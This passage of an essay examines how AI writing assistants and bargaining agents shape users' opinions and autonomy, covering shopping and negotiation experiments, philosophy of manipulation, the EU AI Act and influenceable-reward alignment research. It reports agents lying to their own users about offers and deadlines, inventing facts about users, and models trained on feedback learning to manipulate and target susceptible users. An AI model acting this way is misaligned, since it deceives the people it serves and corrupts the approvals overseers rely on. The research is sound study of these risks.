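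The company that runs the agent could also steer purchases deliberately. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a conversational shopping assistant. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book in two experiments. They picked books randomly chosen to be sponsored substantially more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when they appeared in ordinary search results. Participants could later keep the book or take a dollar instead, a rough measure of satisfaction, and the researchers detected no significant difference between the groups in that choice.

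### Bargaining for real people

A shopping agent chooses among fixed prices, but when agents bargain, the price depends on how well each one represents its user. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees, who let Claude buy and sell belongings for them.

Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and bargained on Slack, the company's messaging service, without asking their users for approval. In the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

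The company also secretly ran three other versions of the market. In one, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, as in the real market. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being given Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller and weaker model.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

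The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

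That is plausible, since few people know what a broken bike should cost. But a group of 28 is too small to show whether people could tell the difference. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time. The split would also be unsurprising if 60 or 70 percent of people could tell that Opus had done better. And rating whether a deal was fair is different from judging whether the agent could have got more.

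Price may also be the wrong measure of success for some people. One participant wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the buyers and sellers were colleagues. Another told the agent to start with very low offers. After the researchers adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices, such instructions had no significant effect on the number of sales or on prices. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one bargained throughout as a sad cowboy. But giving an agent a better model changed the terms more than telling it to be tough did.

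The agents also made choices that their users probably wouldn't have made. One bought a snowboard identical to the one its user already owned. Another explained a late reply by saying life had been busy since moving into a new place, a detail it seems to have invented. This did no harm in a friendly exchange about a day out with a dog, but the agent was making claims about its user's life to the user's colleague.

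This was a small pilot with volunteers who work for the company that makes the models. A simulation of bargaining between companies supports the finding that a better model matters more than better instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gave agents private information about costs and had them agree on supply contracts. In about a fifth of the deals between the weakest models, at least one side accepted a contract that lost it money, while the strongest models never accepted such a contract.

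### Staying involved in the negotiation

Users might get better terms by talking to their agents during the negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, using 11,200 simulated negotiations, such as selling a used car or dividing camping supplies. In some, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In others, another AI model played the user, and the agent could ask it questions and needed its consent to the final deal.

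Agents with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gain was 7.0 percent when the user spoke only at the start and left the rest to the agent. When the user gave only replies like "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain. So the benefit came from what the user said, and simply being asked to approve a deal didn't help.

However, agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 percent of the games. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though there was no time limit. Agents did this even with passive users. It didn't lead to better or worse deals, so a company that checked only the final prices would miss it.

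Since the users were simulated and another model identified the bad behaviour, the exact rates may not apply to real people. But the $52 example shows why approving the final deal may not protect the user. The user sees only the agent's report, not its conversation with the other side, so someone who would reject $48 might agree to it because they think they are getting $52.

### What users want to keep

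People who use agents seem to worry more about what the agents cost and can access than about how they bargain. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 by people who had used OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. An AI model identified the main value at stake in each post and whether the agent's use had met it. "Value" here means anything the user considers important, including affordability, control and moral principles.

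The researchers sorted 21 such values into six groups. Compared with other topics in the posts, users' values came up especially often in connection with the conditions they set for the agent:

- how much it could spend
- which files and accounts it could reach
- what it recorded
- when it had to ask permission
- how they installed it

The quality of the underlying model was not among the topics that stood out in this way. Of the posts about how well the agent had done its task, 67.7 percent said the agent met the value at stake. The figure was 34.7 percent for posts about the burden on users' money or other resources, and 10.7 percent for posts about exposure to risk.

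These percentages don't show how often agents fail, because people mostly write about a risk when something has worried them. Reddit users who install their own agents are also unusual. The focus on costs and permissions may partly reflect what users can see. A user will notice a $200 bill, but not that their agent would have bought a different lamp if the listings had been in another order.

People also want an agent to be more discreet than a person. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, asked 169 participants to judge messages that revealed private information, such as a friend telling someone else about the participant's recent traumatic experience. Each message came in nine versions, which varied in how much detail they gave and how much they revealed about who was involved. Participants accepted fewer identifying details when the sender's AI agent shared the information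 automatically than when the sender shared it personally. An agent that copied its user's habits could therefore reveal more than people would accept from it.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents interviewed people about AI policy and then represented them in a discussion. The 746 participants who passed an attention check preferred representatives that argued more assertively. Being represented by an agent also changed people's own policy preferences less than joining a discussion directly did, perhaps because it exposed them less to other people's arguments.

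In both the dice and the tax experiments that used ordinary language, 74 percent of participants told Köbis and colleagues that in future they would prefer to do the task themselves rather than delegate it. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

The broadest evidence on everyday life comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than mental health, physical health and professional tasks.

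The researchers illustrate this with an invented character, Maya. She approves an agent's reply to her landlord, a cheaper flight, a cancelled subscription and a recipe, each with one tap. She hesitates when it offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay.

People wanted less automation when they expected it to make an activity less fulfilling, and more when they trusted the agent or expected to save money. Worries about privacy were not associated with how much they wanted to delegate after the researchers controlled for other factors. These are correlations in answers about imagined situations, and people may behave differently with a real agent.

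In their written answers, participants often favoured what Wheeler and colleagues call *bounded autonomy*, in which the agent does much of the work and the user stays involved, supervises it or makes the final decision. But making the final decision protects people only if they notice what they are approving. Participants in the investment experiment had final approval of their letter, but 45 of 60 sent one that announced a different decision.

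Yang recommends that an assistant tell the user, separately from the letter, about any important departure from their request and ask for explicit approval. The experiment didn't test this, and extra questions may discourage people from sending the letter. When the assistant only asked whether participants wanted to hear its opinion, 39 percent never sent one.

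## Whether this influence undermines autonomy

Nearly everyone in the writing experiments could have changed or rejected the text that went out under their name, but most philosophers think autonomy requires more than this final say. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes autonomy as the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. Philosophers have long disputed what makes a decision independent, since everyone's opinions come partly from other people.

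### Three accounts of autonomy

Suppose the council asks whether Ruth's street should permanently close to cars on Saturdays. Ruth asks an AI assistant to draft her comment, and the company that makes the assistant has secretly instructed it to favour such closures. The draft praises cleaner air and safer play. It doesn't mention her father or anyone else who can't walk far. Ruth agrees with every sentence and submits it.

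Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished desires from desires about desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. On Frankfurt's account, people act of their own free will when they act on the desire they want to act on. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defined autonomy similarly, as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values.

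Ruth passes this test easily. She cares about clean air, is glad that she does, and would say the same tomorrow. But she endorsed only the sentences she saw, and she never considered whether to leave her father out. A skilled manipulator could also influence what she endorses. Dworkin recognised this problem and required that nothing subvert a person's critical faculties while they reflect. To apply that requirement to Ruth, someone would first have to decide whether slanted drafts subvert her critical faculties.

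John Christman looked instead at how a person came to hold a desire. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their self-reflection must also be minimally rational and free of inhibiting influences and self-deception.

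To apply this to Ruth, someone could show her the hidden instruction and a list of what the assistant left out. If she says she would never have let it write her comment had she known, she wasn't autonomous in this respect, even if she still agrees with every sentence. She was autonomous if she doesn't mind because she has always liked car-free streets. Two neighbours could therefore submit identical comments, one autonomously and the other not. Sharma and colleagues used a similar idea when they looked for Claude users who later disowned what they had done, but they could count only people who had noticed the problem themselves.

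According to relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), autonomy depends on a person's relationships and social position. In some versions, these matter because they help or hinder people in learning to think for themselves. Marina Oshana goes further and argues that people in someone else's power lack autonomy even if they contentedly endorse their lives.

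A relational philosopher would ask whether Ruth could see the assistant's instructions or switch to another assistant, and whether council officers would take a less polished comment seriously. One slanted draft makes little difference to her position. She would be much worse off if the council listened only to polished prose and one company supplied it, even if that company's assistant had no slant.

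### The argument that it does

The case against slanted assistants has four premises.

1. The user doesn't notice the influence.
2. The influence bypasses the user's own deliberation.
3. The user would reject it if they knew about it.
4. Influence of this kind undermines autonomy.

Users of autocomplete can see every suggested word, but most participants in the autocomplete experiments failed to notice the slant and called the suggestions balanced. A minority did notice it. Warnings about the bias did not reduce the shift in people's opinions. Participants who read the warning beforehand knew something about the influence, but they may not have known which of their ideas came from the assistant.

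Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are targets of manipulation won't neutralise it unless they also understand who is manipulating them, how and why. By this standard, the warned participants still hadn't noticed enough, so they aren't a counterexample to the first premise. But hardly anyone would meet this standard for advertising, news or a persuasive friend.

The second premise is the weakest as it stands. It would be more accurate to say that the influence changes what people deliberate about, as the chair of a meeting does by setting the agenda. An image that flashes past too quickly to see does bypass deliberation, but people can read a suggested sentence, and it often gives a reason. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly checked whether they agreed with the suggestions. The assistant interfered earlier, when they would have decided which points to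 look for.

Some users did skip deliberation more literally. Two interviewees began pressing the tab key before they had finished reading. People who approved AI-written paragraphs about politics thought about whether they agreed, but probably not about how extreme they would sound to a stranger. Someone whose agent chooses between two sets of barriers doesn't deliberate about that choice, though she may have decided carefully to leave it to the agent.

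Whether users would reject the influence if they knew about it depends on exactly what they know and what alternatives they have. The writers in Röttger's study generally didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, but those who had just read that it tends to do so kept the AI text about as often as everyone else. Perhaps they accepted seeming somewhat more extreme in exchange for clearer writing, in which case they wouldn't reject the influence even if they knew about it. Or perhaps they didn't realise that the AI had made the paragraph in front of them more extreme.

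They also couldn't choose a version that was as clear as the AI's but no more extreme than their own. With that option, they might have rejected the AI text at once. Christman's test doesn't account for the available alternatives either, though whether people resist an influence may depend on whether they have a good one.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated without losing autonomy. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app called Breakthrough to free herself from convention. The app reminds her of her goals and prompts her to question her habits. She drops several old friends because those friendships seem merely conventional, trains for a triathlon, and fully endorses her new life. Klenk and Hancock think that Cordula is autonomous even though the app has manipulated her.

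"Manipulated" may be too strong a word for Cordula's case, since she chose the app for this very purpose and it helped her examine her reasons. But Klenk and Hancock also give a more general argument. Whenever people endorse an action, we can ask how they came to endorse it, whether they endorse those grounds too, and so on without end. If autonomy required a satisfactory answer every time, nobody would be autonomous. A usable theory of autonomy therefore has to limit how many of these questions need an answer, and manipulation can occur just beyond that limit.

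The fourth premise is easier to defend as a matter of degree. People have somewhat less control over an opinion if someone secretly chose which considerations they saw while forming it. On this reading, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation after one writing task is a small loss. The loss would be larger if the same assistant influenced a person's opinions on many subjects for years, but no experiment has tested this.

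### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion and coercion differ because they are usually open. People who discover they were manipulated feel "played" because they had not understood their own motives.

An assistant with a secret instruction to favour street closures fits this definition well. Its maker intends the influence and hides it, and the influence works partly because accepting a suggestion takes less effort than composing a sentence. Susser and colleagues hold that even manipulation that helps people reach their own goals harms them, because it damages how they decide. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures even though a decorator or a talented student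 might do it better. They accept that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify the harm.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be completely open. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know what he is doing.

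Klenk also points to an odd consequence of the hidden-influence view. A car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride manipulates the buyer only if the buyer doesn't notice, even though the salesman does the same thing either way. This suggests that victims are partly at fault for not seeing through the trick, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining companies.

The objection is weaker if trying to manipulate someone is distinct from succeeding. Susser and colleagues say that attempted concealment is central to manipulation and that the attempt succeeds only if the target is unaware of it, so they can still criticise the salesman for trying. They have more trouble accounting for someone who knows that an assistant is biased, can see how it works, and notices their opinion shifting anyway.

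Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for doing so. Klenk has since renamed this the indifference view because, according to *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" made people picture someone lazy rather than a clever schemer.

The same assistant can be manipulative under one definition but not the other. GPT-3's slanted suggestions in the social media experiment contained reasons. Suppose a campaign group used the same method because it wanted people to understand those reasons. This need not be manipulation on Klenk's definition, but it would be on Susser's, because the group hid what it was doing. If the group chose autocomplete because people press tab without thinking, it would be manipulation on both definitions.

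### A leaning that nobody intended

Both definitions require someone to have an aim, but often nobody has tried to influence users' opinions. For example, a model may suggest that Ruth reply "sounds great" to Tom because people usually write warm replies to their friends, without anyone wanting her to agree with him.

But the company does want Ruth to accept suggestions. It may keep whichever version of the model gets the most words accepted, whether or not those words help people work out what they think. By Klenk's definition, the company could then be manipulating Ruth into pressing the tab key, and her agreement with Tom would be a side effect.

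Klenk also suggested in 2021 that most machines could influence people only by manipulating them, because they couldn't grasp how one thing can be a reason for another. That claim is harder to defend now that AI systems prove theorems. It is still fair to ask whether such a system aims to show people reasons or only to produce text that scores well.

A human example helps distinguish manipulation from loss of autonomy. Helen, a councillor, tells her secretary Martin roughly what she thinks about a planned wind farm, and he writes her letters. Martin dislikes wind farms, and although his letters are accurate, he spends a paragraph on her doubts and only a clause on her support. Helen reads each letter, finds nothing false in it, and signs it.

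Martin is manipulating Helen if he slants her letters on purpose, but not if he has no idea they are slanted. The letters are word for word the same in both cases, and Helen is equally unaware that they misrepresent her. His intentions determine whether he deserves blame, but she loses the same control over her correspondence either way.

Whether Helen knows about the leaning matters more. If she knows and keeps Martin because he is quick, she has accepted a risk and can correct for it. An assistant's unintended leaning can therefore undermine a user's autonomy even if nobody has manipulated the user. Telling users about the leaning should help, but only if they can recognise it in a particular draft.

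### The case for the assistant

People have always formed their opinions with help. Friends change each other's minds, editors cut hesitations, and speechwriters write lines that the public remembers as the president's. Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, argues that our beliefs and preferences are never wholly of our own making, and that assistants don't change this. For centuries the Church had a more pervasive and restrictive influence on ordinary Europeans than a modern technology company has. An assistant that learns what its user likes may even serve that person's own preferences, and it can make choosing easier by narrowing an overwhelming range of options.

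Writing without an assistant has its own biases, since it favours fluent writers and whichever argument comes to mind first. Someone who has held a view for years without finding the words for it may recognise it in an AI draft. Many of the writers in Röttger's study said that the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than the one they had written themselves, and it would be strange to overrule that judgement to protect their autonomy.

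Help with wording matters most to people who would otherwise struggle to be heard. For example, a nurse writing to a hospital board in her third language might manage only "Night shift is dangerous, please more staff" on her own. With an assistant, she can explain what she already knows, that two nurses look after thirty patients and nobody watches the monitors during handover. If she wrote without help, the board might judge her English and miss the point about the monitors. On a relational account, that barrier itself limits her autonomy, and the assistant removes it.

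These are good reasons to think that not every influence on a person's wording is a threat. But an assistant can give the nurse the help she needs with English without favouring a side or making her sound more extreme. Friends and editors also differ from a slanted assistant in that she can ask them what they think, she probably knows some of their prejudices, and they don't all share the same ones. The speechwriter works for the president, whereas the assistant's maker may have interests that differ from the user's.

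The comparison with the Church is not very reassuring, since many people think the Church did restrict autonomy. Danaher accepts that companies may build their own interests into the options they present, and advises users to consider who made an assistant and why. That is sensible advice about deliberate steering, but it is less useful against a leaning the company hasn't noticed.

The writers' preference is strong evidence that they were satisfied, but weaker evidence that the paragraphs represented them well, because AI made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate on average.

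### An assistant that guesses right

Much of the worry so far is about distortion, but the assistant in this hypothetical case causes none. Omar's union asks members about a change to their pensions, which he hasn't thought about. His assistant uses years of his messages to correctly predict that he would oppose the change, and it drafts a reply with the reasons he would find most convincing. He would have written the same thing himself after an evening reading the documents. He reads the draft, agrees and sends it.

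Omar endorses the reply, and he wouldn't object to learning how the assistant produced it. The union gets an accurate account of what he would have thought. But he hasn't weighed anything himself, and if a colleague at the meeting raises an objection that the draft didn't cover, he may have no answer. The prediction is enough if the union only wants to count preferences, but if it wants members to work out a position together, Omar hasn't taken part.

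In practice, nobody could easily tell whether the assistant had guessed Omar's opinion correctly. His agreement with the draft doesn't prove that it had, because reading the draft may have given him that opinion.

An experiment on medical decisions shows how large this problem can be. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI agent that might one day speak for them if they were too ill to decide. Participants entered what mattered to them, including how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. For each of five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, they then chose whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after making each choice.

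Participants said they agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent. In nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, so it matched their original choice in only 56 cases, or about 75 percent. When it contradicted their choice, they then agreed with its recommendation in 9 of 19 cases. A researcher who asked people for their opinion only after they had read the recommendation could have counted all nine as correct predictions.

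This was a small study of imagined situations, and some participants may have changed their minds because the agent's reasons were good. One said she didn't know how to speak for herself and that the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Another complained that the agent was too agreeable to help him think a scenario through. They could both be right, since a fluent account of someone's feelings can help that person understand them, but it can also lead the person to stop thinking about them too early.

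### Who is speaking, and who answers for it

When Ruth's agent tells Tom that she will take part, it isn't obvious who has made the promise. The sociologist Erving Goffman separated three roles that a speaker usually fills at once: the animator produces the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they state. Ruth fills all three when she types her own email. When the agent replies, software produces and chooses the words, and Tom assumes they state Ruth's position.

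Danaher argues that automated messages can be sincere. Someone who dictates three affectionate texts on Monday for a phone to send at random times during the week still means them, as long as the service acts as that person's agent and conveys what they really feel. Danaher also considers the philosopher Evan Selinger's objection that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the recipient at that moment. Danaher accepts this but notes that people also say "I love you" back without thinking.

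The defence works for dictated texts because the sender decided what to say. Ruth's agent, however, announced an opinion on the street closure when she had expressed none. One could fairly say that she never asserted it, but Tom could reasonably rely on the message until she corrected it, because she had chosen to let software answer her email and he had no way of knowing that. People can be answerable for statements they didn't make, much as a shop may have to honour a price that an employee misquoted.

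People's sense of authorship is a poor guide to who is responsible for a text. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Draxler and colleagues found that people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but tended not to name the AI publicly as an author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. A similar gap between felt and declared authorship appeared when participants thought a human ghostwriter had helped them, so it is not unique to AI.

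Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), points out that delegation redistributes responsibility rather than removing it. The paper proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation to an agent. Users must authorise particular activities, set limits, be able to follow what the agent did, be able to stop or revise it, and keep the practical skills needed to supervise the agent.

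Ruth's arrangement is bad by these standards because she gave a general permission weeks ago and found out about the payment afterwards. If the company made such a broad permission the default, it should bear much of the responsibility for what followed. But users are sometimes to blame too. In the dice experiment, the people who turned the dial towards profit had every reason to expect a lie, even though they never specified one.

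Opinions differ on how much responsibility a person can hand over to an AI agent. Several of Sim's participants wanted a doctor or relative to approve any decision about resuscitation. Another would have trusted the agent over a doctor, or over relatives who wanted to keep her alive whatever happened. Human representatives also make mistakes. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that he told the doctor the wrong thing in the panic of her last hours.

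### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. The ban covers a system only if it meets every condition, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The table applies the conditions to an autocomplete tool that a company has secretly instructed to favour one side of a political issue, and to one with a leaning that nobody chose.

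| Condition | Secret political slant | Unintended leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Met | Met |
| It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, because the company hides the slant | Doubtful |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Probably met, since the objective is enough | Only if the effect is large enough |
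| It does so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable | Arguable |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Possible to show for a group, hard for an individual | The same, but probably for fewer people |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Usually not | Usually not |

Autocomplete is unlikely to count as subliminal. The Act refers to subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. *The AI Act explained*, a guide by the law firm Holla, gives the example of text or images shown too briefly for people to recognise. Autocomplete's grey words, by contrast, stay on the screen until the user types. Anyone challenging the tool under the Act would have to show that it is manipulative or deceptive.

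Lawyers could disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques covers an unintended leaning. The word "purposefully" in the ban suggests that someone must intend to manipulate. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that the ban applies even without that intention, and the Act does cover systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that is not their objective. Still, it would be odd to apply the ban to a model that only suggests warm replies more often than cool ones.

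Experiments could help show that people decided differently. In the social media experiment, the share of people who said social media is good for society was ten percentage points higher with the favourable assistant than without one. If the groups were otherwise alike, the assistant changed the answers of at least ten people in every hundred, although those people couldn't be identified. The Act covers the behaviour of groups as well as individuals, so this kind of evidence might be enough if it concerned a real decision, such as a vote or a purchase.

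The requirement of significant harm is the hardest to meet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act's introductory text refers in particular to sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. A slightly warmer opinion of social media is not such an effect. The words "in particular" leave room for other harms, and a lawyer might argue that swinging a close election is one, but a small loss of autonomy would not be enough by itself.

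The ban therefore probably doesn't cover most of the influence researchers have measured. It would be more likely to cover an autocomplete tool that secretly promoted its maker's high-interest loans whenever users wrote to relatives about debt, because some users could lose a lot of money. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) call for chatbot providers to build in safeguards against manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. They also state that a practice the Act permits may still break consumer or data protection law.

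The guidelines also explain that the Act doesn't apply to systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so a European university could repeat the autocomplete experiments. A company could test a slanted version in its own laboratory before launch, but the exemption for such tests doesn't extend to real-world conditions.

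## Why it complicates aligning AI with human values

Developers try to align an AI system with human values by making it act as people would want, and they learn what people want from what people say, choose and approve. AI systems now help produce this evidence. When Ruth skims "I'm fully in favour of the plan" and presses send, the company behind her assistant may record the draft as a success and conclude that she likes car-free streets, even though the assistant supplied that opinion.

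If Ruth still has doubts, someone could find the error by asking her in private. But if sending the message has changed her mind, she will sincerely say in private that she is in favour. A survey then can't show whether the assistant should serve her earlier opinion or her current one.

### How small shifts add up

Invented numbers can illustrate how repeated use could shift a user's opinion. A user's support for a policy is 40 on a 0–100 scale, and the AI system leans towards 70. Each draft expresses a view 30 percent of the way from the user's to the system's, so the first draft expresses a view of 49. After the user sends it, their own view moves 20 percent of the way towards the draft's, to 41.8.

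Each use therefore closes 6 percent (0.3 × 0.2) of the remaining gap between the user's view and the system's. After *n* uses the user's view is 70 − 30 × 0.94ⁿ, which is about 53.8 after ten uses and approaches 70 in the long run. The user moves from opposing the policy to supporting it in steps of no more than 1.8 points.

Friends, experience and old habits of thought may pull the user back. Suppose that with each use, the view also moves back toward 40 by a share *k* of the distance it had already drifted. It settles at the value *v* where the two pulls are equal: 0.06 × (70 − *v*) = *k* × (*v* − 40).

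| Pull back per use (*k*) | View after ten uses | View in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 51.3 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.2 | 43.2 |

The long-run result depends heavily on this pull, so researchers would have to measure it. In the chatbot pilot by Velez and colleagues, people lost about a sixth of the remaining shift each week, which gives a rough estimate. At that rate, someone who used the assistant on this subject once a week would settle near 48, and a daily user would settle near 61.

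These figures assume that the fiftieth slanted draft is as persuasive as the first, which may well be wrong. In the eight-week experiment, people who had more slanted conversations did not change their opinions more than people who had fewer. The pilot tested a chatbot, and people may keep opinions longer once they have sent them to others under their own name.

### Training that rewards influence

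Nobody in this example wants to change the user's mind, but training can reward a system for doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues showed this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), starting from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an AI system's task. This description consists of states of the world, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step.

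The model also includes the person's *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same action can therefore get different scores, depending on which state's reward function is used.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would currently score a conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one makes him a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him two theories totals 0 and showing him three totals 100. A system trained to maximise the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him whenever its horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards, is three or more.

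Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the original one. If the person's average score would be higher after the change, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon, because the gain recurs at every later step and the loss from converting the person occurs only once.

The problem remains when a system optimizes over a short horizon. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later reduces trust in the site somewhat, so a system that counts only immediate clicks will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

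Chatbot training can reward a single reply for influencing the person who rates it. Raters usually judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected their judgement. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people or sound more authoritative than they should. A draft may likewise affect the judgement of the person asked to approve it. In the resuscitation study by Sim and colleagues, participants often endorsed a recommendation that contradicted the choice they had just made. A developer who trained an agent on those endorsements would reward it for contradicting people's choices.

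This argument concerns incentives, which a system may never learn to exploit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would, by training them on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users, and even when only 2 percent were susceptible, they learned to target those users and behaved well with everyone else.

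Real products may be safer because companies don't train only on users' ratings. Unlike users, the Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues examined didn't favor disempowering replies, but it didn't discourage such replies either.

### Which version of the person should count

A developer could try to avoid the problem by deciding in advance whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find a drawback in each.

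| Whose judgement counts | Why it seems right | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Allows any influence that wins their approval in the end |
| The person at the start | The system gains nothing from changing their judgement | Can lock in old views, or push people into a life they come to hate |
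| The person they would have become without the AI | Leaves room for natural growth | Gives up on helping people grow further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | Rules out influence | Often permits only inaction |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | The system gains nothing from changing the future person | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
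| One version that the developer considers correct | Settles the disagreement | Someone must choose the version, and the system may still push people away from it |
| Every version the person could become | The system acts only if none of them would prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Relying on what a person wants at the start can harm that person. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him to write poetry, and keeps urging him after he has become miserable and wants to stop.

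Requiring every version of a person to agree is the safest option for a writing assistant, but it rules out a lot. The assistant could correct Ruth's spelling, since no version of her wants the mistakes. It couldn't suggest a new argument for the street closure if the argument might change her mind and some version of her would object to that. The same rule could stop a tutor from getting a pupil interested in history.

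Good and bad influence can look identical in the framework's mathematics. If the system in Bob's example nagged him to exercise, and he hated the first run but loved the rest, the numbers could be the same, though most people would be far less troubled. The framework also has no direct way to express how people want to be influenced, which is close to what Frankfurt and Dworkin thought mattered for autonomy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and think adding preferences about influence could help.

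They also measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing, which is hard to define for a writing assistant. Without it, Ruth might have written a doubtful reply, sent nothing or used another company's assistant.

A good writing assistant may still be possible despite these results. Each objective fails in some setting, but an assistant that drafts emails doesn't need an objective that also works for Bob and Derek. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without solving the problem in theory.

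### Judging an assistant by its role

Perhaps developers shouldn't try to align AI with people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the common assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value. It also criticises expected utility theory, which treats a rational agent as one that maximises the average satisfaction of its preferences. The paper argues that rational agents need not do this, and that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

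This approach suits writing assistants quite well because similar human roles already have standards. A court interpreter should not make a witness sound surer than she is, even if she would like the result. Someone could similarly compare an AI draft with what the user supplied, looking for added claims or omitted doubts. They wouldn't need to know the user's deepest values or rely on the user's approval.

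The difficulty comes up again when people have to agree on the standards for assistants. A nurse writing in her third language may want an assistant to make her point more forcefully than her English allows, while the hospital board wants to know exactly what she meant. If both sides use AI to write their submissions to a public consultation on those standards, the assistants' leanings could influence the rules that are adopted.

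### Many users, few models

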